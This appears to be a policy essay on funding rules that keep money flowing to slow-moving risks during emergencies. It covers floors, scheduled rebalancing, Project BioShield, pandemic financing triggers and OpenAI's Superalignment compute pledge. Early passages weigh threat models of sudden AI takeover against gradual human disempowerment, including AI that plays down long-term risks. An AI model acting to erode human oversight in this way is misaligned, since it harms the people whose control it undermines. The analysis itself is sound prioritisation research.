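Suppose signs of a harm appear after 5 years, a remedy takes 5 years, and people can correct the problem until 12 years have passed. If they start on the remedy when the signs appear, it is ready after 10 years, with 2 years to spare. Now suppose faster AI progress makes the harm develop twice as fast, so that signs appear after 2.5 years and the chance to correct the problem ends after 6. If the remedy still takes 5 years, it is ready after 7.5 years, which is 1.5 years too late. Waiting for signs then works only if AI also cuts the time for the remedy to less than 3.5 years.

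AI could speed up some of the repair, such as research, drafting laws and finding out who controls which systems. It would do less to speed up elections, court cases or treaties, which take time partly to let people object. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon therefore support both sides, because they imply less time both to prevent a sudden takeover and to repair institutions.

Davidson's point about incentives is strongest when everyone is losing, and much weaker when a few people gain from the change and control the means of stopping it, which he considers more likely. Someone who has become rich and powerful through AI has little reason to reverse the process, even with a truthful AI adviser.

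Davidson also tried to build the best version of the argument he was criticising and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, several countries or blocs develop their own systems, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them. People gain an advantage by giving AI more freedom, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Most of them prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. People who want to know the truth still have truthful AI, but they control a shrinking share of the world's resources. The last step is the weak point, because their share would have to keep shrinking for years even though they could see what was happening and warn others.

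### Applying the three tests

The first of the three tests for neglect is whether work on the slow risks fell below its earlier trend. It probably didn't. Very few people in the field worked on these risks before the 2026 break-ins, and most of the work described here dates from 2024 or later, so the effort has probably grown. The Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for long-term research, did close, but that was two years before the break-ins. Researchers may have put aside work on slow risks to study the incidents, as FBI agents put aside fraud cases, but nobody publishes records of researchers' hours that would show this.

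On the second test, there is no clear sign that new information has made the work less valuable. Davidson's objections are arguments about likelihood, and no discovery since has settled them. Shorter AI timelines make a ten-year research programme less useful, but they also mean institutions might stop needing human work sooner.

The third test is whether finishing late does more harm than the good the same people and money do elsewhere. Nobody can answer this with confidence, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Cotton-Barratt's rule is to divide the stakes by the number of people already working on a problem. With 1,000 people on alignment and control and 15 on gradual disempowerment, one more person would do about 67 times as much good on gradual disempowerment if the stakes were equal. If gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely, as Davidson guesses, the advantage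 falls to about 6.7 times.

That still favours gradual disempowerment, unless people working on it now would achieve less than about 15 percent of what the rule predicts. This is quite possible when nobody has a plan, and Ord's 2014 figure for specific early research was even lower, at less than a tenth. The count of 15 also leaves out academics who study related problems. Including 100 of them would reduce the advantage to a factor of about 0.9, so moving would achieve slightly less than staying.

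The case for more work on power concentration is stronger. Davidson considers power concentration about as likely as a misalignment catastrophe. If three dozen people work on it, the same rule implies that one more person would have about 28 times as much effect there as on alignment and control. The present split would be justified only if work on power concentration were otherwise about 28 times less productive. However, some of this research concerns sudden coups, so hiring more people for it would not necessarily mean more work on slow power concentration.

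## Funding rules that protect slow-moving work

A funder who has decided how much to spend on a slow-moving risk still has to keep the money there during the next emergency, when the person in charge can see the damage from the fast threat but not the damage from delaying work on the slow one. A funding rule commits the money in a calmer year and requires anyone who wants to move it later to give a reason.

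### Floors

A floor is a minimum amount or share of a budget that a funder reserves for one line of work. In a hypothetical case, a funder has to work out the floor for a slow task that needs 18 units of work within six years. The task can absorb at most 4 units a year, because some steps have to wait for others and few people have the right skills. A fast threat dominates the first three years.

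Suppose managers give the slow task 1 unit a year during the surge and as much as it can use afterwards. By the end of year six it has received

3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15 units

The team is 3 units short, so it finishes about nine months late. Extra money in year four doesn't help, because the task can't absorb any more that year. With a floor of 2 units a year, the total is 3 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 18 units, and the team finishes on time.

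To find the smallest floor that works, subtract the most the team can do after the surge from the total, and divide the rest by the length of the surge:

(18 − 4 × 3) / 3 = 2

A four-year surge leaves only two years at full speed, so the floor has to rise:

(18 − 4 × 2) / 4 = 2.5

| Length of surge | Most the team can do afterwards | Smallest floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 units | none |
| 2 years | 16 units | 1 a year |
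| 3 years | 12 units | 2 a year |
| 4 years | 8 units | 2.5 a year |
| 5 years | 4 units | 2.8 a year |

If the surge lasts only a year, managers can stop the slow task and still finish on time. But nobody knows at the start how long a surge will last. If managers choose a floor of 2 units a year and the surge runs to a fourth year, the task ends up 2 units short. A floor of 2.5 protects against that longer surge, but leaves 1.5 units to spare if the surge ends after three years.

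The floor raises the slow task from 1 unit a year to 2. This takes 3 units away from the fast threat during the surge, but the organisation would otherwise have to spend them on the slow task in year seven. The choice is between 3 fewer units against the fast threat now and a nine-month delay later. By the rule of equal returns at the margin, the floor is right only if the delay would do more harm.

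Managers may also treat the minimum as the normal budget. If they spend 2 units a year for all six years, the task gets only 12. The rule therefore has to specify when spending will rise as well as how low it can fall. It should also measure staffing by hours worked rather than funded positions, since the FBI used fewer agents on health care fraud than its dedicated account paid for.

### Scheduled rebalancing

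A funder can use fixed review dates to correct a budget that an emergency has distorted. At each review, every area's share of the budget returns to its target unless someone makes a good case for leaving it. Investors do something similar when a rising market pushes stocks from a target of 60 percent of a portfolio to 70 percent, and they sell some on a set date. Without such a date, the shift can last for years. More than seven years after the September 11 attacks, the FBI was still only considering moving agents back to financial fraud.

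The interval between reviews can determine whether slow work meets its deadline. In the six-year example, suppose managers have been giving the slow task 1 unit a year. If they review it at the end of year one, they can still meet the deadline by raising the figure to 2.5 for the rest of the surge. If they wait until the end of year two, they have to raise it to 4, the most the task can absorb, while the emergency is still going on. By the end of year three they can't meet the deadline, because 15 units remain and the team can do only 12.

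Reviews are also the time to change the targets. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how quickly funders should spend their capital on AI risk. They recommended at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when the field was spending at most 3 percent. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of revising the plan when forecasts change. A funder who went from being almost sure that advanced AI was a medium distance away to being almost sure it was close gained 40 percent, in the model's measure of value, by switching to the best plan for the new forecast. Switching plans after the opposite change in forecast gained 20 percent.

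These figures depend on Cook's best guesses for the model's inputs, and the gains are real only if the new forecast is better than the old one. The figures support changing the targets in response to new forecasts, not news coverage alone.

### Advance funding and Project BioShield

After the attacks of 2001, the US government wanted drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop them, because hardly anyone buys an anthrax treatment in a normal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, Congress responded by reserving $5.593 billion at once for purchases over the ten fiscal years from 2004 to 2013, and it let the health department promise to buy a product up to eight years before delivery. A company could then invest without guessing how much a later Congress would care about bioterrorism.

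By fiscal 2011, later Congresses had taken out $1.461 billion, just over a quarter of the fund:

| Use of the money | Amount | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| Developing drugs and vaccines against the same weapons | $995 million | 2009–11 |
| Basic research on biodefence and emerging diseases | $304 million | 2010 |
| Pandemic influenza | $137 million | 2009 |
| Cancelled outright | $25 million | 2004–05 |

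Two-thirds of this money kept its original purpose but moved from buying finished products to developing them. The influenza money and the cancelled money left that purpose, as did an unknown part of the basic research money. Together they come to between 3 and 8 percent of the fund.

The most direct attempt to spend the reserve on a new emergency also failed. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, President Obama asked Congress to let the government use the fund to buy influenza drugs and vaccines, and the negotiators refused. In 2010 the House voted to take up to $2 billion from it in a bill on disaster relief and summer jobs, but the final law left that out.

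Congress was tempted to draw on the fund because so much of it was unspent. It had expected the health department to commit about $560 million a year, but the department committed $320 million. The fund's first and largest contract, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, collapsed after two years. The original rules were partly to blame, since they paid companies only once a substantial part of the order was delivered, and many promising products ran out of funding long before that. In 2006 Congress allowed earlier payments and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to pay for development, then financed much of that agency's work with money taken from BioShield.

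In terms of the six-year example, Congress had reserved more per year than the work could absorb. It would have done better to spend some of the money early to increase the amount the work could absorb, which is roughly what the later transfers did.

Advance funding also has a legal weakness, because one Congress cannot stop the next from taking the money back. Industry representatives said the transfers made it harder for companies to raise capital for long projects. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that government development funding also reduced the amount companies had to raise.

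### Dated milestones

Milestones divide a long job into parts that an auditor can check. In the six-year example, the milestones would be 2 units by the end of year one, 4 by the end of year two and 6 by the end of year three. The auditor could then report a shortfall while there is still time to correct it.

The VaxGen contract shows how milestones can limit a funder's losses. The government cancelled the $879 million contract when the company missed a milestone in December 2006, which freed about $877 million for other purchases. But milestones only help a funder decide when to stop paying. The government still needed an anthrax vaccine, and by 2011 it had bought 29 million doses of the older one through BioShield.

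A deadline does little if missing it has no consequences, as the Y2K deadline of March 1999 showed. When the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, they gave themselves another year to settle a difficult annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. In November 2026 they were still negotiating, with a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No government faces a penalty for the delay, whereas a contractor that ignores a purchasing rule on post-quantum cryptography can lose its sales.

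### Spending triggers

With a trigger, a funder agrees in advance to spend more when a chosen indicator passes a set level, so nobody has to convince others during a crisis that it is real.

In 2017 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold bonds to investors and promised poor countries money when an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19 they paid about $196 million in April 2020, after a required twelve-week wait from the start of the outbreak. The investors had wanted conditions that were hard to dispute, and such conditions tend to be met late.

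Funding triggers are even harder to time when the remedy is slow. Suppose an organisation's records must stay secret for ten years and its migration to new encryption will take six. A funding trigger protects all of its data only if it goes off at least sixteen years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption. A laboratory demonstration five years before that date could be a reliable sign that such a computer was coming, but it would be too late to protect all the data.

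Triggers are probably more useful for ending emergencies. An organisation that moves its encryption engineers to patching could agree to return them after six months or when the number of flaws under attack falls below a set level, whichever comes first. A manager could ask to keep them longer.

### Separate institutions and OpenAI's 20 percent

A separate team or agency has its own staff, and its leaders have a reason to defend the work when attention moves elsewhere. OpenAI tried a version of this in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it thought might become pressing within the decade. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.)

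Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to that share. His account relies on half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

The promise was meant to guarantee the team a minimum amount of computing power, but nobody defined how much it would get each year. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 was 100 units, the team could have expected 20, 5, or 1 unit in its first year, and the company could have claimed to be on schedule in each case.

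The words "to date" also tied the promise to the company's size in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, 20 units a year, the generous reading, would still have been only 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

Managers then allocated the team's compute through the company's ordinary budget process, reassessing it every quarter and routinely refusing requests for more in between. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the team with Jan Leike, stopped working at OpenAI after he joined the failed attempt to remove its chief executive in November 2023. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse then, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. One said it had been just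 as bad from the start.

Leike blamed this failure on the priority that OpenAI gave to "shiny products". No fast-moving threat caused it, so the case is evidence about funding floors, not about surges of attention. A contract with an outside body that stated an amount for each quarter would have been much harder to ignore.

There is also a reasonable argument against separate teams. OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research organisation and said it did not want to keep them cloistered. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority in the new structure. Researchers who sit beside the people building a model can learn about it sooner and may have more effect on it, but they are also easier to pull onto other work.

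### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 was about as strong a focusing event as any field could have, and governments created new institutions afterwards. One of them, the Pandemic Fund hosted by the World Bank, gives poorer countries money for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Fletcher 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that about $10.5 billion a year in extra international money was needed, so this award was less than 5 percent of one year's gap. The fund depends on voluntary pledges and has no guaranteed income.

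The aid budgets that used to support health systems are shrinking. In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid to pay for defence, one of the few times a government has said both what it was cutting and where the money would go. *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that development banks will probably become the main external source of money for national health systems. Much of that money will be loans, on terms that are mostly secret. A country that borrows for disease surveillance pays for all of it but shares the benefit with its neighbours, so it will probably buy too little.

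Political commitment to pandemic preparedness has held up better than funding. World leaders renewed their commitment at the United Nations in September 2026 and stressed the need for sustained investment, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). The text prepared for that meeting, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

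Some health officials and drug company executives now want governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security and not an optional health expense (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The label could move the work into growing budgets, but it could also narrow what gets funded. Under BioShield, security money bought anthrax and smallpox treatments and nothing for ordinary infections.

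### Spreading money across forecasts

AI safety funders face a particular version of the problem because they don't know how long they have. Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of arrival dates is meant for this situation. In early 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's published estimates implied a 28 percent chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks during the current US presidential term, a 35 percent chance that it would do so during the next term, and a 37 percent chance that it would do so later. On those estimates, a planner who prepared only for the next term, the more likely of the two, would have a 65 percent chance of being unprepared. Kokotajlo's group has since shortened its forecasts considerably, but the same reasoning applies with any numbers.

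Ord distinguishes hedging from betting. A funder who hedges gives early dates a somewhat larger share of the money than their probability, because the world is least ready for them. With Kokotajlo's figures, a funder who doubled the weight of the current term would give it 44 percent of the money (56 parts out of 128) and leave 56 percent for later dates. A funder who bets puts nearly everything on the early date, and Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk may be close to doing that. In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he again argued for a balanced portfolio, while accepting that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected.

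Different people should probably prepare for advanced AI arriving at different dates. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note, recommends that experienced researchers who can start today focus on arrival around 2027. It recommends that funders focus on about 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in two years, which is too little time for a new organisation to hire and train staff. It recommends about 2045 for people trying to improve the long-run future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover.

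The argument depends partly on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. The note's two estimators put this value 29 and 54 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, but one rates both futures about four or five times as highly as the other does, and they describe some of their numbers as illegible guesses. The point about spending is a firmer basis for the division of labour because it doesn't require estimating the future's value.

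### Worldview diversification

Large funders also divide money between broad views of what matters. Open Philanthropy adopted this policy in 2016 under the name worldview diversification. *Worldview Diversification*, from its successor Coefficient Giving, explains the current version and lists four worldviews. One gives priority to measurable gains in health and income, one to preventing global catastrophes, one to scientific and technological progress, and one to reducing the suffering of animals as well as people.

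Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for dividing its money among worldviews. There may be no common scale on which to compare a chicken's suffering with a lower chance of human extinction, and each area has a limited number of excellent projects, so the next dollar does less good as spending rises. Coefficient Giving offers these in reply to the argument that a funder should put all its money behind one worldview if it offers much better opportunities, since a charity, unlike an investor, does not have to fear ruin. Dividing the money also lets the funder keep staff who know each field and can expand quickly if its views change, which slow-moving risks need too.

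In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published the minimum allocations it expected to use. At least half of its available money would go to improving the long-term future. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years, and about a tenth of the money would go to straightforward charity, such as proven health programmes.

Floors this broad would do little to protect work on gradual AI risks. Sudden and gradual AI risks both fall under the long-term future, or under global catastrophes in the newer list, so a funder could move every dollar from gradual risks to sudden ones and still meet the floor. A floor protects work on gradual risks only if its category excludes the work on sudden ones that competes for the same money.

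Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) makes a more basic objection to giving each area a fixed sum every year. Suppose that this year the last $1 million would achieve 10 units of good in area A or 2 in area B, and next year 4 in A or 5 in B. A funder who moves $1 million from B to A this year, then $1 million from A to B next year, gains a net 6 units in A and 3 in B. A fixed yearly floor for each area prevents this trade.

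Sempere considers letting the areas trade with each other but calls such fixes hacks. He would prefer funders to estimate how much a unit of each kind of good is worth, though he admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for long-term risks. Their crudeness is the best defence of floors, because a funder who could measure the value of the next dollar in every area wouldn't need floors.

Slow work also limits trading. In the six-year example, area B could lend money during the surge only if it could use the repayment afterwards. With a floor of 2, the slow task is already due to run at its maximum of 4 from year four onwards, so it could not use any extra money.

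### Plans for the next surge

Political scientists, following John Kingdon, use the term "policy windows" for the short periods when officials are willing to act. Advocates rarely choose when a window opens, but they can have a plan ready.

Jess Whittlestone works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and watched official interest in AI safety rise at the 2023 summit in Britain and drop by the Paris summit of early 2025. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she suggests drafting regulations that governments would reject today but might want after an accident. She also recommends making the case for AI safety more widely and looking for policies that also serve governments' other goals, such as preparing for crises.

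Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, agrees about preparing early but is much warier of raising public interest. He argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the economy and the national mood shape the law more than the merits of any proposal. For issues that will inevitably become prominent, such as jobs, he therefore favors having ideas ready that politicians will find attractive. For example, someone who expects pressure to tax AI companies could persuade likely supporters now that a higher corporate tax would work better than a tax on each unit of text a model processes. He thinks rules that need precision, such as safety standards for the most advanced models, should stay out of the headlines while experts and companies agree on them.

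Leicht acknowledges that his advice delays the public's say. Supporters of regulation reply that companies won't compromise without public pressure, and he calls that a rational response if industry refuses to negotiate. His advice poses another problem for slow-moving risks, because an issue with no prominence may get no money.

The encryption warning of December 2026 came when a plan was already finished. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards more than two years earlier, so governments could tell organisations within about a day what to install. If the warning had come in 2021, the advice would have been to wait. Nobody has a comparable plan for the gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

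Preparing a plan costs much less than carrying it out, but a small team has to revise the plan every year to keep it current. That team is an easy target for cuts because nobody uses its work until a surge of attention creates a chance to carry out the plan. Funding this team is probably the best use of a small guaranteed minimum budget.

### Objections to floors, and review rules that answer them

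Funding floors can also protect outdated work. When Congress considered cutting BioShield in 2010, former senator Bob Graham called the plan "an extremely negative development", while George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org said the whole fund prioritized an extreme scenario. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Smith thought the country needed antibiotics far more than anything BioShield could supply. If he was right, a funding floor that Congress created after one sudden attack was drawing money away from antimicrobial resistance, a slow-moving risk.

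The funding floor should expire after perhaps five years unless reviewers from outside the programme would fund the same work if they were starting again. Any money this frees should go first to another slow-moving risk. Otherwise, every review will become a chance to divert the budget to other work.

Floors can also split a small budget into amounts too small to be useful. A foundation with $600,000 a year and six floors can give each area $100,000, which may not pay for one experienced researcher. Coefficient Giving accepts that smaller donors may do better to concentrate on a single area. A floor has to pay for at least the smallest team that can do the job. At each review, a funder should merge or drop floors that fall short, and agree with other funders on who will cover the areas it leaves.

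The most serious objection is that a funding floor could hold back the response to a real emergency. A separate emergency reserve partly solves this problem. In 2009, Congress could refuse to spend BioShield money on swine flu because it funded the response through the same emergency spending bill. An organisation without a reserve needs an exception to the floor. Open Philanthropy described a sensible one in 2018, for chances to do a huge and unusual amount of good in exchange for a modest and ordinary loss to another area.

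Managers will be tempted to see every emergency as unusual, so the exception should require approval from someone who does not run the emergency response. The exception should be a loan with a repayment date, and no larger than the slow task can spare. In the six-year example, a floor of 2.5 during an expected three-year surge leaves 1.5 units to lend. A floor of 2 leaves nothing to lend, so approving an exception means accepting that the slow task will finish late.
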